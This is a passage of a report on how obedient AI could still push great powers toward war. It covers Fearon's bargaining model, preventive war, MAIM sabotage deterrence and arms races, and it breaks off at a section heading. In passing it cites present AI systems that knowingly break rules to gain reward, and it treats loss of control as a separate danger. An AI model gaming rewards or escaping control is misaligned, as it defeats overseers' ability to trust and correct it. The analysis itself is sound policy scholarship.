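# How Benign AI Could Still Lead to War Between Great Powers Through Human Decisions

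## What the claim says and why war needs explaining

Some writers on AI and international security argue that advanced AI could help cause a war between great powers even if no AI system ever disobeyed, deceived or turned against its owners. A great power here is a state able to fight a major war against any other. Today that means mainly the United States, China and Russia, all of which have nuclear weapons. In this view, presidents, party leaders and generals still decide whether to fight, but AI changes what they fear, what they believe about their rivals, how long they have to decide and what they would lose in a war.

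In *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might*, Singer (2026) expects no government to hand a nuclear launch decision to a machine, because political leaders guard that decision more closely than any other. But Singer argues that AI already makes people more likely to start a nuclear war, because it feeds arms races, adds to miscalculation and enables weapons that leave less time to think.

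The claim is about how likely war is, which nobody can measure well. *AI takeoff and nuclear war*, an essay on a period in which AI automates research and technology advances much faster than it does now, offers a rough reason to care anyway. Suppose that such a period is as likely to cut the yearly risk of nuclear war to a tenth as to multiply it by ten. If the risk today were 1 in 1,000 a year (an illustrative figure), the average of the two outcomes would be 5.05 in 1,000, about five times today's risk. The average is higher because the bad outcome adds 9 in 1,000, while the good one removes only 0.9. The tenfold figures are a very rough guess, so the calculation shows only that uncertainty about the effect is not reassuring. Finding out whether the risk would rise requires examining the mechanisms.

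*AI and the Probability of Conflict*, a forum essay, concludes that artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches people at most cognitive tasks, would not greatly raise the chance of war if its owner fully controlled it. The essay imagines two rival states that each try to build AGI. One reason for its conclusion is that nuclear weapons would still deter the stronger state from attacking a challenger. One reader objected that the essay misses the main danger, since an AGI would not stay under control as people ran it at ever greater power. The author replied that most discussion already deals with disobedient AI, and that somebody should also work out the risks of obedient AI if it has any chance of arriving.

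The claim assumes that AI is obedient, which is a generous assumption. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) cites present systems that knowingly break rules in pursuit of reward, and it treats loss of control over AI as a danger separate from war. Assuming obedience lets us see how much danger would remain if AI could be controlled.

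### What "benign" covers

A benign AI is a system that tries to do what its user or owner wants, does not deceive them and has no aims of its own. This definition does not require goodwill toward the owner's rivals. If asked, one benign system would help the US Navy find Chinese submarines, and another would help Chinese planners hide them. Each system gives its own government honest answers but may well help that government mislead a foreign one.

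A benign system can also be wrong. A chatbot misidentified a Chinese ship's cargo as nuclear-weapons components and so nearly led US forces to board the vessel in 2026, according to the CNN reporting in The Straits Times' *Flawed AI-linked intel almost led US to board China ship* (2026). The chatbot may have been benign despite this error.

The argument should therefore be tested against a stricter case, in which both governments have an accurate adviser, meaning a benign AI whose forecasts and reports are also reliable. Some of the proposed routes to war depend on mistakes, such as a false alarm or a bad estimate of the enemy's strength. Better AI would prevent those mistakes, so these routes would become less worrying as the technology improved. A route that remains when both governments have accurate advisers is more serious, because making the AI more competent would not remove it.

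A reliable AI adviser can still lack information. If it can't see inside a rival's laboratory, it says so and gives sensible odds. It also can't make its government listen, or guarantee that the government will keep a promise ten years from now. A common reply in forum debates, that a well-aligned adviser would simply warn its government against a ruinous war, assumes that governments fight because nobody warned them.

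### Accidents, misuse and structure

Analysts used to divide AI risks into accidents and misuse. An accident is harm from a system that behaves in a way nobody intended, like a self-driving car that misreads the road. Misuse is harm from a person who uses a working system unethically, for example by faking a video to disrupt an election. *Thinking About Risks From AI* (Zwetsloot and Dafoe, 2019) argued that these two categories were incomplete and added a third, structure. A technology can change people's surroundings and incentives so that even well-meaning and competent people make dangerous choices.

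Zwetsloot and Dafoe use railways as an example. Before the First World War, European armies relied on interlocking train timetables, so a government had to mobilise quickly and fully or not at all. On one prominent reading, this helped to start and spread a war that many states entered for defensive reasons. The trains worked as designed, and nobody misused them. Historians still argue over how much the timetables mattered, as Zwetsloot and Dafoe acknowledge, so the example is more useful as an illustration of this type of harm than as evidence for it.

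Zwetsloot and Dafoe's 2019 example from AI concerns nuclear deterrence, which depends on second-strike capability, the ability to retaliate with nuclear forces that survive an attack. If AI analyzes sensor data well enough to track a government's previously safe missiles and submarines, that government may fear losing them all in one attack. In a crisis, that fear puts pressure on even a defensive government to escalate first. (Escalation is a rise in the scale, intensity or stakes of a conflict, whether or not anyone intends it.) AI would have raised the risk of war even if the fighting that followed involved no AI. Zwetsloot and Dafoe left open how plausible this scenario was.

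They also distinguish misuse, accidents and structural risks by asking what would happen if one person were different. Misuse would stop if the person responsible had better intentions, and an accident probably would not happen if the engineer were more careful, but a structural risk would stay about the same. They compare this to an avalanche, and suggest it may be more useful to ask why the slope became so steep than which event set it off.

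In practice, these categories overlap. When an Uber test car killed someone in 2018, the crash looked like a failure of machine vision. Investigators later found that the car had detected the victim early enough to brake, but that engineers had switched off the emergency braking because they feared jerky stops would make the car look bad beside competitors' cars. The accident was therefore also a result of competition. Competition between states could similarly push governments to field military AI before it is safe, and could make the assumption of benign AI harder to satisfy.

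Other writers categorize these risks differently. In *Overview and Analysis of Transformative AI Misuse*, Martin uses "misuse" for every catastrophe caused mainly by human decisions, including one in which the owners of an aligned AI use it to wage an extinction-level war. Martin ranks war as the biggest threat in the survey, but describes the scores behind the ranking as first intuitions.

The word "misuse" leads people to look for a culprit, whereas "structural", as Rohin Shah remarked in the discussion under *Why I hate the accident vs misuse AI x-risk dichotomy*, sounds as if no particular person or organisation was in the wrong. That would wrongly excuse a government that orders an attack. Benign AI could lead to war through accident, misuse or structural pressure. A false report that sets off a crisis begins as an accident, and a ruler who uses AI to fight a war for private gain is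 misusing it. Fear of what a rival will be able to do next year is fully structural, since it can put pressure on cautious leaders who have good information and no wish to fight.

### Two faithful systems, two governments

Technical alignment means getting an AI system to pursue the aims its designers intend. Success would make AI benign, but it would not make the aims of different governments compatible. If Beijing wants control of Taiwan and Washington wants to prevent it, aligned AI systems would help each government pursue its own plan, and the conflict between them could remain.

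Rendall and colleagues expect states and leaders to demand AI that serves their own interests rather than humanity's. They argue that states that don't put power first are likely to lose influence to those that do, and that this may threaten catastrophe even if AI systems are aligned. This prediction is based on competitive pressure, and the same paper also gives reasons why faithful AI might help keep the peace. Economic growth could ease tensions over scarce resources. AI could monitor arms-control agreements, and its judgement in a crisis might be less distorted by emotion than that of humans. It might also give states new ways to bind themselves to their promises.

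Governments with opposed aims are at peace most of the time, so a clash of aims, with or without AI, is not enough to explain war. It gives governments something to fight over, but we still need to explain why they would fight when they could bargain.

### Why war is a puzzle

The political scientist James Fearon gave this question its standard form in *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995). War kills people and destroys wealth, and both sides know this before they start. In principle, they could agree beforehand on whatever division of territory or influence the war would eventually produce, and keep what the fighting would have destroyed. Fearon therefore asks what prevents two governments from reaching a settlement that both would prefer to war.

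Many familiar explanations do not answer that. The lack of a world government to stop wars does not explain why two states would choose a more destructive way to settle a dispute over a less destructive one. A state may fight because it expects to gain more than it loses, but it might gain more still from a deal that gave it nearly the same result without the losses. Even the old idea that a declining state attacks a rising one is incomplete, because the rising state has good reason to prevent an attack by making concessions while it is still weak.

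Fearon's complaint also applies to the security dilemma, in which steps one state takes to make itself safer make another state less safe, so the other responds in kind. Much writing on an AI arms race uses this idea, and it may describe the race correctly. But by itself it explains why two states would arm and distrust each other, not why they could not then bargain. Any account of how AI leads to war has to explain that failure to bargain as well.

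### The bargaining range in numbers

Take two states, A and B, in dispute over something worth 1 to whoever holds all of it. If they fight, each has a 0.5 chance of winning the whole prize, and each loses 0.1 in the fighting whatever the result. War is then worth this much to A:

0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0 − 0.1 = 0.4

The calculation for B is the same, so each state would rather have any peaceful share above 0.4 than fight. B gets more than 0.4 as long as A gets less than 0.6. Every split that gives A between 0.4 and 0.6 is therefore better than war for both. These splits make up the bargaining range, the set of peaceful settlements that both sides prefer to fighting. The range is 0.2 wide because a war would destroy 0.2, which peace leaves for the two states to divide.

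In general, if A would win with probability p and the two states' costs of war are c<sub>A</sub> and c<sub>B</sub>, the range runs from p − c<sub>A</sub> to p + c<sub>B</sub>. As long as war costs both sides something, the lower end is below the upper end, so there is room for a deal.

Under the formula, a shift in power, including one caused by AI, moves the range without closing it. If better AI raises A's chance of victory from 0.5 to 0.8, the range moves to between 0.7 and 0.9. This is bad for B and unfair, but B prefers even the worst share in that range to a war it would probably lose. If the two states had been splitting the prize evenly, B now has to give something up. The risk of war arises if B does not believe in A's new strength or does not believe that A will stop at that concession.

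A lower cost of war, by contrast, narrows the range of deals that both sides prefer to fighting. If drones and software cut each side's loss from 0.1 to 0.01, the range shrinks to between 0.49 and 0.51. Higher stakes have the same effect, because Fearon measures costs against the value of what is in dispute. If the prize becomes ten times as valuable and the destruction stays the same, a cost of 0.1 becomes 0.01. An acceptable deal still exists, but a small disagreement about who would win is now enough to keep the two sides from finding it. *AI and the Probability of Conflict* suggests that AGI could lower the cost of war, since software costs almost nothing to copy and leaders might believe that a war begun in cyberspace would stay there.

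Nuclear weapons, by contrast, greatly widen the range of settlements that both sides prefer to war. If all-out war would do 0.9 worth of damage to each side, fighting is worth −0.4 to each, and any split is better, even one that gives a state nothing. This makes a deliberate nuclear war between great powers very hard to explain. An explanation has to add something, such as leaders who expect the fighting to stay limited or who think the missiles are coming whatever they do.

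The result rests on three assumptions, which Fearon considers mild. First, there is some true probability that A would win, even if neither government knows it. Second, leaders do not prefer an even chance of everything or nothing to a certain half, though Fearon allows that Hitler may have had this preference. Third, the prize can be divided finely enough for some division to fall within the range.

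### What can defeat a settlement

Five things can keep two states from reaching a settlement in the range. Fearon analyses three that can do so even when both governments are rational: private information, commitment problems and indivisible stakes. His article sets aside the other two, which are leaders who do not bear the costs of war, though it calls them very important in practice, and plain error and bias. None of the five makes war certain. *War Is in the Error Term*, a later article, argues that Fearon's conditions are necessary for war but not sufficient, and that explaining any single war is like explaining why a coin toss came up "heads". The theory can therefore show that AI makes war more or less likely, but it cannot be used to predict when a war would come.

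**Private information.** Governments know things about their own forces and willingness to fight that their rivals do not. They cannot simply tell each other, because each can get a better deal by exaggerating its strength and resolve, and each knows the other has the same temptation. In Fearon's example, two parties bargain over $100, with war costing each of them $20. If both feel sure of victory, both expect $80 from fighting, and no division of $100 gives $80 to each. AI may worsen this problem because it is harder to count than ships or missiles, so rivals can disagree widely about how much an AI lead is worth on the battlefield. States also have reason to keep new capabilities secret, since demonstrating one to prove their strength gives a rival a chance to learn and respond.

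**Commitment problems** arise when both sides can see a deal they would like, but one cannot trust the other to keep it later. The main case is preventive war, which a state starts now to avoid facing a stronger rival later. The rising state can promise to be generous once it is strong, but nothing will then force it to keep that promise. AI could create this problem if one state seemed close to a decisive strategic advantage, a lead large enough to impose its will on all others. A commitment problem could also block an agreement to slow an arms race if neither side could check that the other was complying. In a preemptive attack, by contrast, a state strikes because it believes the other side is about to strike. AI that threatened second-strike forces would strengthen that motive, since waiting could mean losing the means to retaliate, and a promise not to strike first would offer little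 reassurance in a crisis.

**Indivisible stakes** are prizes that seem impossible to split. In 1870 France and Prussia went to war after a dispute over which prince should take the Spanish throne, which only one could hold. Fearon doubts that indivisibility explains many wars, because states can add money or link one issue to another. The United States bought Louisiana and Alaska, and in 1898 President McKinley looked into buying Cuba to avoid a war over it. Powell (2006) goes further and argues that indivisible stakes are really commitment problems. AI could create new disputes of this type. *AI takeoff and nuclear war* describes a scenario in which one side wants nobody to build powerful AI and another is determined to build it. Control of the first superintelligence, AI that far exceeds people at most cognitive tasks, might also look like an all-or-nothing prize. But by Powell's argument,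 its owner could share the benefits, or some of the power, if the others had reason to believe that the sharing would last.

A deal within the bargaining range is better than war for each state, but it may not be better for the leader who decides. A ruler who gains territory, glory or a longer hold on office from a war in which other people die may find no peaceful offer good enough. AI could widen the gap between a ruler's interests and his country's by replacing soldiers and officials whose cooperation he now needs. *AI takeoff and nuclear war* raises the possibility that dictators will come to hope for absolute power without human support, but suggests that rapid AI progress probably would not have a large overall effect on this cause of war.

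**Misperception** can cause a war even when a settlement exists that both governments are willing to keep. People under stress misread evidence, believe what flatters them and cling to the first plan proposed, so a leader can mistake an exercise for an invasion and order an attack. AI could bring this about through false reports, weapons that leave less time to check those reports, and decisions that people hand to machines to keep up. Rapid change makes the problem worse, because leaders would have to judge the meaning of technologies that did not exist a year earlier, with no similar crisis to learn from.

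## Attacking before a rival pulls ahead

Two governments could fight a preventive war over AI even if neither misjudged the other or wanted war for its own sake. The cause would be the commitment problem described above, since nothing would force the rising state to keep a promise of restraint.

*Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) explains why such a promise would be especially hard to believe from a country close to a decisive strategic advantage, using the United States as its example. Suppose Washington staked money or its reputation on a pledge never to threaten China's survival. The penalty for breaking the pledge might look large today but trivial beside what AI later allowed the United States to gain. American voters might not mind a broken promise to an adversary if their own country benefited. Foreign governments usually punish a cheat in later dealings, but they could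 do so only if they still had some bargaining power. The officials who made the pledge might also leave office, or want different things once dominance was within reach.

Fearon reaches the same result with fewer assumptions. In his 1995 model, each government knows exactly what the other wants, and those wants never change. A rising state's promise not to demand better terms later still fails, because once it is stronger it can get them without fighting, and so it will ask for them. His example is Iraq's seizure of Kuwait in 1990, which would have raised oil prices by reducing competition among sellers, whatever Saddam Hussein intended.

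### The condition for attack

In the earlier bargaining example, two states divided a prize worth 1 a single time. In Fearon's model, they divide it again every period, say every year. State A is rising and state B is declining. Each period A proposes a split, and B either accepts it or fights. The winner of a war keeps the whole prize from then on. Both states value a gain one period away at a fraction δ of the same gain today, where δ is somewhat less than 1. With δ = 0.9, receiving 1 in every period is worth 1/(1 − 0.9) = 10 in total.

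Let p<sub>1</sub> be A's chance of winning a war now, p<sub>2</sub> its higher chance from the next period onward, and C<sub>B</sub> the total cost of a war to B. Fighting now is worth this much to B:

(1 − p<sub>1</sub>)/(1 − δ) − C<sub>B</sub>

If B keeps the peace, A will be stronger next period and will then demand as much as B would give up to avoid a war. That leaves B with 1 − p<sub>2</sub> − (1 − δ)C<sub>B</sub> per period. A can make up for this only by being generous now, and the most it can do is let B have the entire prize for one period. Peace is therefore worth at most:

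1 + δ[1 − p<sub>2</sub> − (1 − δ)C<sub>B</sub>]/(1 − δ)

B attacks if fighting is worth more than that, which simplifies to:

δp<sub>2</sub> − p<sub>1</sub> > C<sub>B</sub>(1 − δ)²

Roughly, B attacks if its coming decline is large compared with what a war would cost it.

Suppose B has an even chance of winning today and a war would reduce its payoff by 0.05 per period, making the total, C<sub>B</sub>, 0.05 × 10 = 0.5. Fighting now is worth 0.5 × 10 − 0.5 = 4.5 to B. If B's chance of winning is about to fall to 0.1, A will later leave it only 0.05 per period, so peace is worth at most 1 + 0.9 × 0.05 × 10 = 1.45, and B attacks. Both states would have preferred a deal that gave B 0.46 in every period, which is worth 4.6 to B and spares A a war, but A cannot bind itself to keep giving B that share.

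| B's chance of winning later | B's cost of war per period | Value of fighting now | Most that peace can be worth | B's choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.05 | 4.5 | 1.45 | Attack |
| 0.45 | 0.05 | 4.5 | 4.6 | Peace |
| 0.1 | 0.6 | −1 | 1 | Peace |

In the last row, which represents a war as destructive as a nuclear one, B never attacks, however far it expects to fall. Fighting is worth −1 to B, while even total surrender is worth 0. Fearon's inequality as printed gives 0.31 > 0.06 for these numbers, which would mean attack, but it has A demanding 1.5 of a prize that is only worth 1. We therefore cap A's demand at the whole prize.

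Whether B attacks depends on how fast power shifts as well as how far. With the lower cost of war, B attacks if its chance of winning falls from 0.5 to below about 0.44 within a single period. But if the chance falls from 0.5 to 0.1 over eight periods, in steps of 0.05, and we apply the same test at each step, B never attacks. A can make up for each small loss with a good offer in the meantime, but it can't offer enough in one period to make up for the whole shift at once.

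In this model, B attacks because it fears the peace terms it will have to accept later, not because it fears being attacked. If B could commit to fighting next period rather than accepting worse terms, A would have to offer more, and B would have no reason to attack now. But B can't make that threat credible, just as A can't make its promise credible. The two governments also agree about the odds, both now and later, so B would still attack even if each had an accurate adviser reporting the figures in the first row.

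### How AI could shift power so quickly

Military power usually changes slowly because it depends on factories, shipyards and trained people. Software can change faster because a developer can easily copy a finished system and run many copies at once. The worry is an intelligence recursion, the term Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) use in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* for AI doing AI research by itself. Each generation of systems would design a better one, which would then do the next round of research faster. A country that starts a few months before its rival could end up far ahead, because it would spend those months improving faster than the rival yet can. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) quotes Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, who thinks a few months could separate roughly human-level systems from substantially superhuman ones.

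That lead would then have to become military power. Hendrycks and Khoja mention missile defences, drones and destructive cyberweapons, but think the larger advantage would come from inventing and fielding new weapons faster than anyone else could counter them.

Michael Mazarr, a political scientist at the American research organisation RAND, doubts it would happen this way. In *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, he expects superintelligence to arrive through many small steps and at different times in different fields. Scientists would still have to validate discoveries and factories make the goods, so many of the advantages would take years to materialise. In Fearon's terms, Mazarr is describing the fall in eight steps rather than the single-step fall that Hendrycks and Khoja describe.

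Nobody has observed full recursive self-improvement, so the evidence on its speed is mostly expert opinion. Rendall and colleagues cite a 2023 survey of 2,778 AI experts on what would happen once AI outperformed people at most tasks. More than half saw at least an even chance that technology would advance over ten times faster within the next five years. But armies may not adopt new technology as quickly as it is developed.

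### Why obedience makes the fear worse

A state that might lose control of its superintelligence has its own reason to slow down. Its rival would face the same danger, so the two governments could bargain over how to avoid it. Benign AI removes that reason. The leading state can use all of its new power however it likes, and the state behind it knows this. The AI's obedience doesn't make the leader's promises more believable either, because a system ordered to leave China alone today would obey a different order tomorrow.

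*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) builds this into a mathematical model of a race. If the leader builds AGI and controls it, the follower is left with almost nothing. If the leader loses control of it, both are ruined. The paper contrasts this with a nuclear standoff, where a first strike pays only if the prize is worth more than

V* = [I + (1 − π)D]/π

Here π is the chance that the strike destroys the enemy's arsenal, D is the damage from retaliation if it doesn't, and I is the immediate loss from acting. With D = 100 and I = 1, the prize must be worth 102 to justify a strike with an even chance of success, and 910 if the chance is one in ten. Fear of retaliation therefore holds both sides back, and the paper argues that nothing similar would restrain an AGI race because the loser could not hit back.

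This last step assumes that AI can overcome nuclear deterrence. A commentary from LawAI, a legal research institute, argues that if deterrence survives AGI, the winner of the race will not "rule the world". James Fearon has since argued that deterrence will survive, in a chapter of Perry World House and RAND's *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025).

A rival might still attack out of fear. Private companies lead AI development in the United States, but a foreign government may not see them as separate from the state. Patell and Guest cite research on how Chinese military analysts reacted to AlphaGo, the Google DeepMind program that beat the best human players of the board game Go. The analysts treated the company's abilities as an extension of American state power.

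In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) use this fear to argue against racing. People who want the United States to race usually assume that superintelligence would give a decisive military advantage and that states act rationally to survive. But a rational rival that also expected such an advantage would have good reason to stop the United States before it won. The belief that the winner takes everything is therefore a poor reason to expect a peaceful race, though this argument doesn't show that the belief is true.

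### Threatening sabotage

A frightened government has options short of war, most obviously sabotage. *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026) models the United States and China as players in a Prisoner's Dilemma, where each side does better by acting against the other, although both would gain from cooperating. Cooperation gives the fastest economic growth, but the equilibrium is for each country to sabotage the other. Adding "wonder weapons" or the option of a preemptive strike makes the situation less stable. Root finds some room for cooperation when the model includes dangers to both countries, such as misuse, misaligned AI and the spread of dangerous systems. Benign AI would remove the danger of misalignment, and with it some of the reason to cooperate. These results depend on the model's payoffs, and the real governments may see theirs differently.

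In 2025 Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety, the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, who then ran the data company Scale AI, proposed turning this urge to sabotage into a form of deterrence, which they called Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM. Hendrycks and Khoja restate the reasoning in their reply to critics. A state with sole control of superintelligence could dominate every other state, and no assurance it gave would satisfy them, so they would treat an attempt to build it as a threat to their survival. They could also sabotage the attempt, because the data centres are too large and give off too much heat to hide easily underground, security at most AI companies is lax, and the supply chains for the best chips are fragile.

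Rival states therefore threaten to wreck the project. They would begin with spying and covert sabotage, such as corrupting a training run, then move to open cyberattacks, and bomb data centres only as a last resort. Each government would say in advance which activities would provoke it, the clearest case being AI that improves itself without human involvement. Governments would also avoid protecting their own projects so heavily that rivals panicked, and over time they would add inspections. If the scheme worked, no state would try for dominance, because it would expect to lose its investment.

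MAIM's name recalls mutual assured destruction, the Cold War balance in which each side could destroy the other even after suffering a first strike. Nuclear deterrence relies on the threat of punishment after an attack, while under MAIM a state threatens to sabotage a rival's AI project before it is finished. MAIM can therefore work even if the victim never learns who did the damage. Hendrycks and Khoja compare it with American action against Iran's nuclear programme and call both preemption. By this report's definitions, such sabotage is preventive, because it targets a rival's future strength and no attack is imminent.

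A government can sabotage a project in time only if it knows how far the project has got. Mazarr doubts that intelligence on a rival's AI would ever be good enough to justify starting a war. He expects each side to watch the other with near paranoia, in "a hair-trigger balance of AI terror". But *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, predicts that China, at least, will follow American projects closely, because American security probably isn't good enough to keep Chinese intelligence out. Hendrycks and Khoja accept that poor visibility is dangerous but say that any race to superintelligence would suffer from it, with or without MAIM. That is fair, but MAIM also requires governments to be ready to act on what they think they see.

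**Red lines.** Governments would also have to agree, at least roughly, on what counts as going too far. In interviews reported in *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026), researchers disagreed about whether red lines for autonomous AI research would work, and even supporters saw problems. One participant said that the more concrete a red line becomes, the less it has to do with the intelligence explosion people are worried about. A red line defined only as "self-improvement" would cover much ordinary work, because researchers have long used software to improve software. A line drawn too early could also hold back useful research.

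David Abecassis of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute warns that a recursion might take only days or weeks, too little time for anyone to respond. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that most projections have it taking months or years, and that deterrence can work without precise lines. American generals have suggested that a devastating cyberattack on critical infrastructure could bring a nuclear response. They never specified how devastating, and nobody has taken down the American power grid. But everyone would notice a national blackout, while a company could automate the last part of its research without any outward sign, which weakens the comparison.

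**Whether sabotage would work.** Mazarr argues that neither country could hit the hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's homeland without using nuclear weapons. In an earlier critique, he and two RAND colleagues, Iskander Rehman and Karl Mueller, argued that the threat might not deter anyone. A state whose project is sabotaged loses about as much as one that gives its project up, so it may as well keep going and hope to avoid sabotage. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum's *Against racing to AGI* (2025) expects security to improve as projects grow and win state backing. If hackers and saboteurs could no longer get in, MAIM would depend entirely on the threat of missiles, which the paper calls dangerously unstable.

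Hendrycks and Khoja reply that the policy would be useful even against a state determined to race. Such a state would have to spend heavily on protection, which would slow it down, and its refusal to negotiate would reveal what it wanted. Its rivals "could then justifiably consider sober next steps". But those steps could well include a preventive war, so if MAIM fails, it could bring on the war it is meant to prevent. Hendrycks and Khoja themselves say that a country with a weak AI programme, such as Russia, might prefer outright war if it lost hope of disrupting its rivals or stealing their best models.

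### Reasons to expect no attack

Researchers disagree considerably about how likely a preventive attack is. Patell and Guest place Hendrycks and his colleagues at the high extreme and Burdette and Demelash at the low one. In *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, a RAND working paper, Zachary Burdette and Demelash (2025) assume that progress toward AGI continues and examine how governments would respond. After working through three scenarios, they judge the probability of war to be low in absolute terms. They also find that a state is more likely to attack to keep a monopoly on AGI than to stop a rival from getting one.

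Fearon's arithmetic fits that second finding. If a monopoly on AGI gives a state a 0.9 chance of winning a war, and that chance will drop back to 0.5 when its rival catches up, then with the same low cost of war, fighting now is worth 8.5 and peace at most 5.05. The gap of 3.45 is a little larger than the 3.05 for a state that expects to fall from 0.5 to 0.1. The state with the monopoly would also have seen for itself what AGI can do, so it would be less inclined to dismiss the danger.

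The later version of the paper, *Evaluating the Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced AI*, keeps both conclusions. Jack Clark, a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic, reports in his newsletter *Import AI 430* (2025) that the risk depends on how leaders expect power to shift, how well an attack would work, what the attacker would lose, and whether leaders think conflict with the rival is coming anyway. An attack is most likely if leaders believe that AGI will bring explosive growth and decisive military advantages, especially if they also expect the change to be quick and the first state's lead to last.

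Fearon's model does not include how well an attack would work. In the model, the winner of a war keeps the prize for good, but an air raid on data centres might only delay a rival. In the first row of the table, a one-period delay would let B keep about 0.45 for that period instead of 0.05. A raid would then not be worth it if B's losses from it exceeded about 0.4, although a war that settled the matter for good would be. Rebuilding might take years if chips were scarce, or go quickly if copies of the software survived elsewhere.

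Rendall and colleagues take the danger of an AI race very seriously, but they also have doubts about preventive war. Superintelligence is still theoretical, and policymakers with no experience of it are likely to treat it as science fiction. Cyberattacks might not destroy a rival's programme, though bombing might. But the United States and China both have nuclear weapons, and it is hard to imagine either going to war with the other over research that looks harmless.

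Doubt that AI will give a rival a decisive advantage is probably protecting the peace for now. According to Mazarr, most reports on official thinking in China describe a gradual competition in which putting AI to use matters as much as having the best model, while American officials assume that they are ahead and can stay there. IAPS notes that influential people in China are more often sceptical that language models will lead to superintelligence. Patell and Guest point out that even a government that took superintelligence seriously might be unsure whether a decisive advantage is possible, whether the United States is on course to get one, and whether Washington would use it to threaten other countries' survival. If it thought each was 50% likely, given the ones before it, it would put the chance of all three at one in eight.

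But disbelief could disappear quickly. Rendall and colleagues note that President Trump already says "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!", and visible recursive self-improvement in a rival's laboratory would convince people whom no paper could persuade. Clark thinks that warning leaders how powerful AI may become could itself make an attack more likely, which puts anyone who advises governments in an awkward position.

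The risk of nuclear retaliation is the stronger reason to doubt that a government would attack, but Rendall and colleagues reply that leaders have taken such risks before. In the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, the United States was prepared to risk nuclear war to get Soviet missiles out of Cuba. A government might do the same to stop a rival from gaining a decisive advantage, and they think this especially likely if the rival's AI were clearly undergoing an intelligence explosion.

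The last row of the table treats nuclear war as certain, but a leader who orders a limited strike accepts only a chance of it. Suppose B expects to fall to 0.1, a limited war would cost it 0.5 in total and a nuclear war 6, and its chance of winning is the same either way. B then attacks if the risk of nuclear war is below about 64 per cent. If nuclear war were ten times as costly, the limit would drop to about 6 per cent. These figures are only illustrations, but they show why the threat of retaliation may not deter a leader who thinks losing the race means losing everything.

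The Cuban case only partly supports the reply. Several of Kennedy's advisers wanted to bomb the missile sites, but he chose a naval blockade and then a bargain, which included a secret promise to remove American missiles from Turkey. He ran a serious risk of nuclear war, but partly to avoid attacking first.

### What governments have done before

States have repeatedly attacked the nuclear programmes of countries that could not retaliate with nuclear weapons. Israel bombed an Iraqi reactor in 1981 and a Syrian one in 2007, and Israel and the United States bombed Iranian nuclear sites in June 2025. Even these attacks had mixed results, since Iraq went on to build a larger, secret weapons programme after 1981. The milder forms of sabotage in MAIM are closer to Stuxnet, malicious software widely attributed to the United States and Israel that wrecked centrifuges at an Iranian enrichment plant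 around 2010. Iran neither went to war over it nor gave up enrichment.

Against other great powers, governments have talked about attacking and then held back. The United States was the only country with nuclear weapons from 1945 until the Soviet test of 1949, and some American officers and officials argued for war before the Soviet arsenal grew. In 1950 the Truman administration disowned a speech by its navy secretary, Francis Matthews, that suggested such a war, and the air force suspended a general who had talked of destroying Soviet nuclear sites. The Eisenhower administration ruled out preventive war again in 1954. This is the nearest precedent for a state attacking to keep its monopoly, the case that Burdette and Demelash think relatively more likely, and the United States did not attack. Attacking would have been dangerous, because the American arsenal was small at first and the Soviet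 army could have overrun much of western Europe.

In 1963 Kennedy had his envoy Averell Harriman sound out the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, about stopping the Chinese nuclear programme, but Khrushchev showed no interest. Lyndon Johnson's advisers decided against an unprovoked strike in September 1964, a month before China's first test. A State Department study had concluded that a Chinese bomb would not change the balance enough to justify the risks, or in Fearon's terms, that the expected shift was too small. In 1969, after Soviet and Chinese troops fought on their border, a Soviet diplomat asked an American official how the United States would react to an attack on China's nuclear sites. China already had the bomb by then, and the Soviet Union did not attack.

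These cases favour the sceptics, since the United States and China can both retaliate with nuclear weapons whatever happens to their data centres. But they don't show how a government would behave if it expected a much larger shift in power than the one from China's first nuclear bomb. Evidence on that has to come from before nuclear weapons, when preventive motives were common among great powers. The historian A. J. P. Taylor, whom Fearon quotes, even claimed that every war between them from 1848 to 1918 began as a preventive war.

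In Fearon's own, more careful reading of 1914, German leaders feared the growth of Russian military power even though it might never have led to a Russian attack. A stronger Russia could have pushed harder in the Balkans, and Austrian and German leaders feared that this would break up the Austro-Hungarian Empire. Russia might have liked to promise restraint in return for peace, but nobody could have enforced such a promise, so it was hardly worth proposing. At the start of the crisis, German leaders seem to have hoped that Russia would give way over Serbia, so they did not simply decide to attack before it grew stronger. But their fear of a stronger Russia made them much more willing to risk a war that they might otherwise have avoided.

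Fear of falling behind in AI could lead to war in the same way, even if no one decides to bomb a data centre. Taiwan makes a large share of the world's advanced chips, and Rendall and colleagues warn that an AI race would make a crisis in the Taiwan Strait more likely to lead to war. A government that expected to be far weaker in two years would have less reason to back down in such a crisis, even if the crisis had begun over something other than AI.

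## Arms racing between powers that both want safety

A government that doesn't want to attack anyone may still build weapons in case another country attacks it. Its rivals can't be sure what the weapons are for, so they build more of their own, and both sides may end up poorer and less safe than before. Jervis (1978), in *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma*, contrasted this with ordinary life, where people can usually protect themselves without alarming others, for example by putting bars on their windows. But Britain needed a navy large enough to keep its shipping lanes open, and a navy that size could also raid other countries' coasts and cut off their trade, whatever the British intended.

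Good intentions today don't solve the security dilemma, because no government can bind its successors. Fearon objected that the dilemma explains why states arm but not why they can't then reach a deal. We therefore have to ask when arming frightens a rival and how an arms race could prevent a deal.

### What makes the dilemma worse

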